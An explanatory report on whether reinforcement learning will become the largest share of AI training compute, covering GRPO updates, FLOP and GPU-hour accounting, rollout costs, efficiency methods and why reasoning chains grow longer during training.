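# Will long reasoning and agentic tasks make reinforcement learning the largest part of AI training compute?

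## What would it mean for reinforcement learning to dominate training compute?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in several stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL began as a small addition to the first stage. Since then, the attempts have grown from short answers to long written reasoning, and then to hours of work with software tools, so each one takes more computation to produce. Whether RL will use most of a model's training compute (the arithmetic chips perform to train it) depends partly on how far this growth goes and partly on what one counts.

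### The stages of training

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and other data and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

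Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, which is the same next-token prediction on selected data such as code or records of models using tools. Everything after that is called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods for it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is best. RL with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer.

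Post-training has shifted towards large-scale RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the earlier pattern in 2022. Developers trained a model to imitate human demonstrations, trained a "reward model" on human comparisons, then ran RL against its scores. Lambert dates the change to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which made large-scale RL the main part of post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls RL the second stage of training and credits it with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

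### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), is a fairly clear example of how RL works.

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24. The model writes a group of, say, eight complete attempts, called rollouts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ, and perhaps two of them reach 24. A grader, here a simple program, compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

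The next step turns rewards into "advantages", which measure how each rollout did relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. With two successes in eight rollouts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two correct rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get about −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

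Training then goes back over the eight rollouts and changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong ones less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a correct solution tried a failed approach before recovering, the update reinforces the failed approach too. Two mechanisms keep the change small. The first removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction from its value when the model wrote the rollout. The second penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The cycle then repeats with new problems.

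Older RL methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate how good an attempt is. The critic is typically as large as the model in training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO drops it and uses the group's average score instead. But that average is only informative if the group is reasonably large, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than other methods need. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reason to change the model, though the rollouts took just as much compute to generate.

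Pretraining has no counterpart to the writing step, since its text already exists. This is the main reason why longer attempts make RL dearer.

### From a ratio to a share

In this report, RL dominates training compute if it accounts for more than 50% of the compute in a model's final training run. The final training run is the one that produces the released model, from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training.

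Most published figures are ratios of RL compute to pretraining compute. If training consists only of these two stages, a ratio of $r$ means that RL's share of total training compute is $r/(1+r)$.

| RL compute as a ratio of pretraining | RL share of the two together |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% (parity) | 50% |
| 400% | 80% |

The two measures are nearly the same when RL is small and differ more as it grows, so "RL is at 50%" can mean a third of the total or half of it. The table also implies that RL's early growth adds little to total compute relative to how much RL is multiplied. A developer whose ratio is 1% can multiply RL compute by a hundred and only about double the total. Doubling RL again from parity adds another 50% to the total.

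If training includes stages besides pretraining and RL, RL makes up a majority of compute only when it uses more than all the other stages combined. For example, if pretraining takes 100 units of compute, mid-training 15 and RL 110, RL is the largest stage but uses only 49% of the total.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured for one model or for a family of models, because several models can share one pretraining run. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If a base model took 100 units of compute and three models built on it took 40 units of RL each, RL would account for 29% of the compute that went into each model, but 55% of the compute the developer used for the whole family, with the base counted once.

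### What to count, and against what

Compute can mean the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), the hours for which chips were busy (GPU-hours, after the graphics processors that do most of this work) or the money spent. These would agree if chips always ran at the same fraction of their top speed. They do not, and this fraction, called utilisation, tends to be lower in RL because so much of the time goes on generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, convert between the units like this:

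$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

They assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. If pretraining runs at 25% and RL runs at 5% on the same chips, each RL operation occupies a chip for five times as long. An RL run with 20% of the FLOP of pretraining would then take just as many GPU-hours, so RL would account for 17% of their combined FLOP but 50% of their GPU-hours. If RL utilisation were 10%, its share of GPU-hours would be 33%.

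Nobody outside the laboratories knows well how large the gap is. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% for RL in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the geometric midpoints, an operation in RL costs a little over twice as much as one in pretraining under the first range and about seven times as much under the second. It is therefore much easier for RL to overtake pretraining in dollars than in FLOP.

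RL's share of training compute also depends on what is counted in the numerator. Some sources count only RL, while others count all of post-training, which is always at least as large. It can be hard to say which parts of post-training are RL. Preference fine-tuning, for example, may use RL or simpler methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert describes a more recent pattern, which Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced and DeepSeek V4 and others adopted, where the developer uses RL to train a set of specialist models and then merges their skills into one final model by on-policy distillation. In this last step, the final model generates its own rollouts and the specialists act as teachers, guiding it token by token. That is post-training but not RL in the narrow sense. The final model depends on the specialists' RL, but counting only the final model's own training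 would leave that RL out.

The choice of denominator can change the answer more than either of these. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax, and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that are never released.

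MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending, $141 million and $216 million over a year, when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each sum with the models the company released over a year beginning one quarter later, because the spending comes before the release. They took the FLOP count of each model's final run, including post-training, mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. They ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws to account for uncertainty about utilisation, chip prices and undisclosed FLOP counts. For OpenAI, they reused an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. That estimate compared the company's 2024 spending as reported in the press, including about $5 billion on R&D compute, with the estimated cost of final runs for models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter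 of 2025.

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI has described the reported OpenAI figures as "quite uncertain". MiniMax's higher percentage is largely due to its Hailuo family of video models, one of which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs would probably have a larger share of FLOP. Still, only a very large error would turn 10% or 20% into a majority, and final runs have a minority share at all three companies, which differ considerably in size and business.

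If final runs take 9.6% of R&D spending, RL could make up 60% of the final run and still account for less than 6% of the R&D total. The opposite case is just as possible. If RL were only 20% of the final run but a third of all other R&D spending, it would take about 32% of the total, with only about 2 percentage points of that in the final run. The RL spending outside the final run would include trial runs, abandoned models and rollouts from RL-trained models that are used as training data for other models.

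The denominator can also include the compute companies use to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, so reinforcement learning's share of OpenAI's total compute would be roughly half its share of R&D compute.

Figures from late 2026 suggest that a single training run still costs far less than a company's total compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On the chip that Denain and Wu assume, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million. Anthropic's own chips and prices are different, and the cost would be several times higher at RL's lower utilisation. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure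 between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Pretraining falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while "post-training and RL" rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections or estimates. More importantly, the 55% covers all post-training, not just RL, and is a share of all the compute the two companies use, including what they use to serve customers. If the estimate is right, post-training has become the main use of their compute. That could be true even if RL were a minority of the FLOP in every model they released, because the 55% includes experiments as well as final training runs.

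## What does one step of reinforcement learning cost?

RL's total compute is the number of rollouts multiplied by the compute per rollout. Most of the compute for each rollout goes to generating it and learning from it, and a simple rule gives a reasonable first estimate of both.

### Counting the operations

In a forward pass, a language model processes a token, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ parameters therefore needs about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affected the result and takes about twice as many operations, or $4N$ FLOP. Training on one token takes about $6N$ FLOP in total.

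Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, $N$ counts only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of the two models in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active.

A pretraining token therefore costs $6N$, while RL adds $2N$ for writing the token first. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on RL for hard problems, counts the compute of a run this way:

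$$\text{FLOP} = 2N\,T_{\text{gen}} + 6N\,T_{\text{train}}$$

Here $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of tokens the model processes while producing rollouts, and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the number it trains on. If the two are equal, RL takes $8N$ FLOPs per token by this count, only a third more than pretraining, and three quarters of that compute goes to training.

Researchers differ in which operations they count. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) puts GRPO at $10N$ because its implementation runs the model over each finished rollout again to record each token's probability before the update. Comparing the model with a reference copy, as the original GRPO does, would add $2N$. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts $6N$ and leaves generation out. One group's figure for a run could therefore be at least two thirds higher than another's for the same run.

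### Discarded rollouts, long contexts and graders

The $8N$ figure assumes that the model trains on everything it writes. In practice developers often discard the groups that are all right or all wrong. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of 80 methods, give the probability of such a group. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the group has $G$ independent attempts, it is

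$$P = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table below applies this to groups of 16, the size Xiaomi used, assuming that the developer generates new groups until the batch is full.

| Chance of solving each problem | Groups discarded | FLOP per token trained on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost none | $8N$ |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | $8.5N$ |
| 5% or 95% | 44% | $9.6N$ |
| 1% or 99% | 85% | $19.5N$ |

Discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails adds little compute unless the problems are very easy or very hard for the model, when it adds a great deal. A smaller group takes less compute to generate but is more likely to be discarded. With eight attempts per group and a 90% success rate, 43% of groups are discarded.

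Generation can use most of the FLOP. In the baseline run of *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter agent, generation accounted for 89% of FLOP and training for 11%. Since processing a token during generation takes a third as many FLOP as training on one, the model must have processed about 24 tokens during rollouts for each one it trained on. Those 24 tokens include text the model read as well as text it wrote, and agents that act over many turns read a lot.

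Long contexts add a cost that the parameter count misses. Through attention, a model compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context, so the work per token grows with the length of the text before it. The formula in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) has a term for this that rises in proportion to sequence length. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the architecture that Xiaomi published is enough for an estimate. Ten of its layers attend to the whole context, each with 128 attention heads that use vectors of 192 and 128 numbers. With $s$ earlier tokens, a forward pass needs about

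$$2 \times 10 \times 128 \times (192 + 128) \times s \approx 819{,}000\,s \text{ FLOP}$$

per token for attention. The other 60 layers look back only 128 tokens and add under 1%. Since $2N$ is 84 billion for this model, attention costs as much as everything else once the context reaches about 100,000 tokens. Averaged over a whole rollout, it adds about 5% to the compute at a length of 10,000 tokens, 63% at 130,000 and nearly 490% at a million. These figures assume that each rollout is one unbroken context. Xiaomi's rollouts can split into several shorter ones, which would make attention cheaper.

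Attention uses little of the compute in pretraining because most documents are short. The American developer Reflection AI estimates in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that attention made up about 2% of the FLOP in pretraining Beam.

Grading can take almost no compute or quite a lot. A program that compares a number with the right answer needs no GPU. A model that reads a rollout needs about $2M$ FLOP per token, where $M$ is the grader's active parameters, and more if it writes out its reasoning. For many of its coding tasks, Xiaomi uses an agent as the grader. The agent receives all 16 attempts at a problem, compares the quality of the successful ones, and can run its own tests.

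### Why RL takes more chip time than its FLOP suggest

A model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do a little arithmetic with them. In training, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the parameters. Memory speed therefore tends to limit generation, while training tends to run closer to the speed at which the chip can do arithmetic.

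*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example using Nvidia's H20 chip, which can do 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Generating text for 64 requests at once needed about 11 operations per byte, so when the chip used 80% of its memory bandwidth, it used only 12% of its arithmetic capacity ($0.8 \times 11/74$). The H20 has unusually little arithmetic capacity for its bandwidth, so most other data-centre chips would leave more of theirs idle on the same workload.

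The usual remedy is to generate more rollouts at once, so that each fetch of the parameters is used for more of them. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) quadrupled the batch on fixed hardware at Tencent and generated text 2.29 times as fast. But larger batches can make each rollout less useful. When they doubled the batch in a GRPO run without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach the same score. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size avoided this for batches of up to 1,024 problems with eight rollouts each, and cut the time to the target score by up to 29%. With larger batches, the model learned less from each rollout. Xiaomi also saw diminishing returns from larger batches in early experiments, and changed its optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes,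 before the main RL run.

Long rollouts make large batches harder to run. For each rollout, the chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so it does not have to process those tokens again. Because each rollout has its own cache, batching does not reduce the amount of cache data the chip must read per rollout. As the caches grow, fewer rollouts fit in memory.

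Rollouts also differ in length. In the simplest form of RL, training starts only when the last rollout in the batch has finished, so a few long ones can leave the other chips idle. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch of 512 rollouts in which 80% finished within 3,000 tokens and about 5% ran up to the length limit. In the paper's baseline system, 74% of the rollout capacity was idle. The paper puts rollouts at up to 70% of training time and computational resources when the limit is 16,000 tokens.

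Other measurements vary widely. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took 49% of training step time on their ordinary workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Earlier studies in their survey report shares from about 70% to over 90%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports nearly 70%. If generation uses a quarter of a step's FLOP but takes 70% of its time, each operation in generation takes about seven times as long as one in the rest of the step.

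This explains why Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. As a partial check, Reflection AI measured utilisation in Beam's pretraining at 21% in steady operation and 18% including recovery from restarts, towards the lower end of the 15–35% range. In mid-training, utilisation was 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. RL also trains on long contexts, so even its learning stage, which doesn't include generation, may well be less efficient than pretraining.

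Some of that fall comes from the way Reflection AI counts. Its FLOP figure leaves out attention, so the 7.7% understates how much arithmetic the chips did at long contexts. The figure also leaves out recomputation. In long-context RL, Reflection AI saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. This takes chip time because it adds roughly another forward pass of work, or $2N$ per token. Beam's pretraining did not need recomputation.

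### A large step in practice

In each reinforcement learning step for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi generated 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts, or 25,088 rollouts in total. Together they contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, or roughly 110,000 to 150,000 per rollout. At $8N$ FLOP per token, one step takes about $10^{21}$ FLOP, not counting attention and discarded rollouts.

| Part of the step | Share of RL cost |
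|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8% |
| Training on them | 43.5% |
| Grading | 12.7% |

Generation and training cost Xiaomi almost the same, although the formula gives generation only a third as many FLOP. Each generation FLOP therefore cost up to three times as much as a training FLOP. The true ratio is probably lower, because the formula omits generation FLOP spent on discarded groups and on work repeated after interruptions. The split is much more even than in the studies where rollouts take 70% or more, perhaps because Xiaomi uses most of the efficiency methods described below.

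Reflection AI's run divided its GPUs much less evenly, with between 3.9 and 5.4 generating rollouts for each one training, or about 80–84% of the total. The two runs differ in model, hardware and tasks, and neither split reliably indicates what another developer would see.

### How much RL would match pretraining?

Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 30 trillion tokens. At $6N$ per token, that is about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. An RL token costs $8N$, so the same model would reach parity after

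$$30 \text{ trillion} \times \frac{6N}{8N} = 22.5 \text{ trillion RL tokens}$$

The number of active parameters cancels out, so this ratio holds for a model of any size. The number of rollouts those tokens represent varies. The last column below adds the attention estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with attention in pretraining treated as negligible.

| Length of each rollout | Rollouts for parity at $8N$ | Rollouts for parity with attention |
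|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2.25 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 130,000 tokens | 173 million | 106 million |
| 1 million tokens | 22.5 million | 3.8 million |

At Xiaomi's batch size, 173 million rollouts of 130,000 tokens would take about 6,900 steps, while Xiaomi's published timeline of its run covers 30 steps.

The basic example, with its 22.5 trillion tokens and 6,900 steps, leaves out attention and discarded rollouts, and including them would bring parity closer. Attention alone would cut the number of steps to about 4,200 if each rollout were a single context. RL would also reach parity in GPU-hours sooner than in FLOP. If RL ran at the midpoint of Denain and Wu's main range and pretraining at the midpoint of its own, RL would match pretraining's GPU-hours after about 3,000 steps. With the lower range in their appendix, it would take fewer than 1,000.

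The table also shows why rollout length matters. Parity takes billions of rollouts at 10,000 tokens each, but only a few million at a million tokens each. With the shorter rollouts, a developer would have to find enough worthwhile problems to supply billions of them. Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, so the numbers in the middle row are within reach of a well-funded developer if it can afford rollouts of that length.

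### Making rollouts cheaper

Engineers have several ways to cut these costs. Most of them keep the chips busier, and a few reduce the arithmetic itself.

**Asynchronous training** removes the wait between generating and learning. The developer splits the chips into two pools, one that generates rollouts continuously and one that trains on finished rollouts and periodically sends back new parameters. Among the systems that Gholipour and colleagues survey, AReaL raised throughput by a factor of 2.77, and LlamaRL made each step 10.7 times as fast for a model with 405 billion parameters on 1,024 H100 chips.

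The drawback is that the data can be stale, because the model may have changed between writing a rollout and learning from it. Developers correct for this with importance weights, which divide a token's probability under the current model by its probability under the version that wrote it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the token's weight is 1.5. As the two versions move apart, the weights vary more and the updates become noisier. Xiaomi sets a staleness limit of 4 and, at the start of the run, ignores tokens whose weight is below 0.2 or above 5.

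Nobody has established how quickly quality falls as data gets older. According to Gholipour and colleagues, most systems choose one limit on data age and report results only for that limit, although one method, VCPO, stayed stable with data up to 128 steps old. A speed-up in steps per hour may therefore overstate the gain in learning per hour.

**Interrupting and resuming rollouts** keeps long rollouts from holding up a batch. When Xiaomi has enough finished rollouts, it pauses the rest and continues them after the update. The new parameters make the old KV cache invalid, so the model has to reprocess the entire history before it writes another token. A single rollout may also contain passages from several versions of the model. APRIL, which starts more rollouts than it needs and carries the unfinished ones over, raised throughput by 22.5% on average and by up to 44%.

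**Scheduling by length** groups rollouts that take a similar time. Zhang and colleagues start more rollouts than they need, train on the short ones as they finish and return to the long ones later. This cut the idle share from 74% to under 6%. On logic puzzles, their model also reached the baseline's score with about 41% fewer samples. That second gain probably comes mostly from the order of the problems rather than from busier chips, because short answers tend to belong to easier problems and sorting by length gives the model a simple curriculum. Sorting also changes what each batch contains, which a developer might not always want. Another scheduler in the survey, RollPacker, sped up whole training runs by a factor of 2.03 to 2.56.

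**Speculative decoding** uses the arithmetic capacity that generation leaves idle. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass, keeping those that fit its own probabilities. Fetching the parameters takes most of the time, so checking six tokens takes little longer than generating one. With exact checking, the rollouts have the same distribution as if the main model had generated every token, so the method adds no stale data. TLT, one of the systems in the survey, made training 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast.

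The main model keeps changing during RL, so the draft model's guesses get worse unless developers update the draft model too. Xiaomi retrained its draft model on early rollouts from the RL run. The main model accepted 31.3% more tokens per check on average with the new draft design than with the old one. *EfficientRollout* uses a compressed copy of the main model instead of a separate draft model.

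**Low-precision generation** stores numbers in fewer bits, which reduces the data fetched from memory. Xiaomi uses a 4-bit format for the expert sub-networks during rollouts. But rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, so the model being trained differs a little from the one that generated the rollout, even with no update in between. Gholipour and colleagues note that these errors build up over long rollouts. Xiaomi limits the problem by applying the same rounding during training.

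Processing **shared prefixes** only once reduces the compute needed for learning instead. Some methods for training agents give the model more detailed feedback by treating each step of a rollout as a separate example that includes everything before it. The model then processes the same early text many times. In *psRL*, Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that learning took 40–58% of RL time with step-by-step or branching rollouts, compared with 19–32% with ordinary ones. Their system processes shared text once and raises training throughput by up to 5.2 times. In *HARTS*, Meng, Bao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group report gains of 4.77 to 10.45 times on software tasks.

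These are the largest speed-ups here that do not rely on stale data, but they apply only to the learning stage. They are also measured against a baseline that repeats a lot of work that ordinary rollouts would never create. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, about 12% of the text in ordinary rollouts matched an earlier prefix, compared with about 95% after they split the rollouts into steps.

Developers can also avoid generating rollouts that would teach the model nothing. GRESO uses a problem's past results to predict whether a new group of rollouts will be all correct or all wrong, and skips the group if so. It reached about the same quality with up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts. ESPO stops rollouts that look likely to fail, which saves over 20% of tokens, though 2.7% of the stopped rollouts would have succeeded. The choice of which rollouts to stop does seem to matter, because stopping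 the same proportion at random gave a score of 42.4% on a mathematics competition, compared with 46.3% for ESPO.

Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the total, because scheduling, interruption and speculative decoding all reduce the time lost to long rollouts. Once one of them has done so, there is less lost time for the others to recover. Gholipour and colleagues sort the methods into seven families, and researchers have measured the added benefit of combining families for only two of the 21 possible pairs.

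### Would cheaper rollouts mean less RL?

Efficiency techniques affect RL's share of training compute differently depending on whether compute is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. Skipping useless problems and sharing prefixes reduce both FLOP and GPU-hours. Asynchronous training and scheduling mainly save GPU-hours and leave the FLOP per rollout about the same. Speculative decoding saves GPU-hours but adds FLOP, because the main model also checks drafted tokens that it then rejects.

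RL's share of compute also depends on what developers do with the compute they save. Suppose pretraining and RL each take 100 GPU-hours, and an improvement halves the GPU-hours needed per rollout. If the developer runs the same number of rollouts, RL's share falls from 50% to 33%. Doubling the number of rollouts keeps the share at 50%, and tripling it raises the share to 60%. RL's share of FLOP can rise even when its GPU-hours stay fixed. If RL uses 20% as many FLOP as pretraining, doubling its utilisation would let the developer run twice as many rollouts in the same time, which would raise RL from 17% to 29% of the two stages' combined FLOP.

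Developers will probably spend at least some of the savings on more RL, as long as it keeps improving their models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 as Xiaomi spent more on RL, and Reflection AI saw no sign of a plateau in Beam's results. Whether developers run enough extra rollouts to raise RL's share of training compute depends on how much the model learns from each one and on whether they have enough good problems to use.

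## Why do chains of thought grow during training, and what keeps them short?

The longer each rollout is, the fewer rollouts RL needs to match pretraining's compute. Developers can cap rollout length, but within the cap a rollout ends when the model produces a stop token. Length can therefore change during training, and in the first reasoning models it mostly increased.

### Why longer attempts earn more reward

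Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 30% of its tries and can always tell when an answer is wrong. If it stops after one try, it succeeds 30% of the time. If it checks its answer and starts again after a failure, it succeeds 51% of the time. With success rate $p$ per try and up to $k$ tries in the same rollout, the chance of ending with a correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Now suppose that half the rollouts in a GRPO group stop after one try and half check and retry once. The average reward is about 0.405. Rollouts that check score about 0.105 above that on average, and those that stop early score about 0.105 below it, so the update makes the tokens that begin a check more probable. Longer rollouts are reinforced because they are right more often. A simple correctness reward doesn't penalize length, so training favors using many more tokens even for a small gain in accuracy.

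Each extra try adds less than the last. In this example, the second try adds 21 percentage points, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10. On a problem that the model already solves 95% of the time, a second try adds less than 5. So the pressure towards longer chains of thought is strongest on problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't. Real models also miss errors and sometimes abandon correct answers, so the benefit of checking runs out sooner than the formula suggests.

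### The length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek ran RL on its pretrained base model without first training it to imitate worked solutions, and used simple programs to reward correct answers and the right format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

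Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates from the published length curve that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly the first 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of them. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The average response had been far shorter than the old limit, so the limit probably constrained mainly the longest attempts at the hardest problems.

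DeepSeek also counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the responses had also grown several times longer. The timing of "wait" is more informative. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

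Some of this behaviour exists before RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to R1-Zero's base model and found that it wrote things like "wait" and went back over its work. They also found that R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Checking may still be useful, since a model may check most on problems it finds hard, but this result does mean that reflective words are a poor measure of good reasoning.

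RL does not always make responses longer. In *Rank-R1* (2025), which trained models to pick the most relevant document for a search, rewards rose throughout training but responses did not get noticeably longer. The paper suggests that the task was too simple to need long reasoning, and that the starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, reasoned well enough before RL.

Making a model write more does not make it reason better either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly made responses much longer but left accuracy about the same. Responses from DeepSeek's smaller models also grew longer and more repetitive during RL, without any meaningful improvement on AIME.

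### Growth that comes from the training objective

Some of the growth comes from how the loss is calculated rather than from better reasoning. The original GRPO formula averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.

In the earlier example with two successes in eight, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58, whether it is 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long. The table shows how strongly the update pushes against each token at those two lengths.

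| How the loss is scaled | Each token of the 1,000-token rollout | Each token of the 10,000-token rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the rollout's own length | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |
| Divided by a constant, here 10,000 | −0.000058 | −0.000058 |

In the first row, the update discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short one, so training favors longer wrong answers. Among correct answers it favors shorter ones, because their tokens are each reinforced more strongly.

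Liu and colleagues propose the correction in the second row, which divides every rollout by the same constant. Their method, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Under both methods, responses got longer as rewards rose. But when rewards began to level off, responses kept getting longer only under ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems.

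This experiment separates the two kinds of growth most clearly. Some of the growth remains after the correction and comes with higher rewards, while the rest is produced by the uncorrected formula. The experiment was small, and it doesn't settle how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the formula. Liu and colleagues found the same flaw, division by length, in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older RL algorithm whose formula doesn't include it.

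The same flaw can also shorten responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favours shorter responses when it trains only on correct rollouts and longer ones when it trains only on wrong rollouts. The bias should therefore add the most length early in training or on hard problems, when most rollouts are wrong. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the shortening and lengthening effects usually roughly balance in GRPO. In GSPO, a variant that decides whether to ignore whole responses rather than single tokens, correct rollouts tend to dominate the update, so responses keep getting shorter.

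Correcting it by counting every token equally gives the 10,000-token wrong answer ten times the total influence of the 1,000-token one. MiniMax ran into a version of this problem when it extended rollouts to 80,000 tokens for *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Large negative updates built up in the later parts of long responses, and training became unstable. MiniMax responded by stopping rollouts that had begun to repeat themselves, limiting the size of updates and combining token-level with rollout-level averaging.

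Xiaomi chose a compromise for MiMo-V2.6 that averages the loss within each prompt's group of rollouts and then across prompts, which Xiaomi says keeps responses from growing too quickly. One likely reason is that a plain average over all tokens gives the prompts with the longest rollouts the most influence on the update, because they supply most of the tokens.

### What holds length down

The simplest way to keep chains of thought short is to limit context length. A rollout that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally earns no reward, even if its reasoning was sound, so RL favours attempts that finish in time. A limit that is too low also penalises good reasoning that needs more tokens. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes how the DeepScaleR project raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, with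 better performance each time. Responses do not always grow to fill the limit, however. They settled at about 9,000 tokens under a 24,000-token limit in one project and about 5,000 under a 16,000-token limit in another.

Developers can also reduce the reward for long answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several ways to do this. DAPO penalizes a response once it passes a set length and increases the penalty as the response gets longer. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and trains the model to follow it. LEASH strengthens the penalty during training when responses exceed the target length and weakens it when they are shorter.

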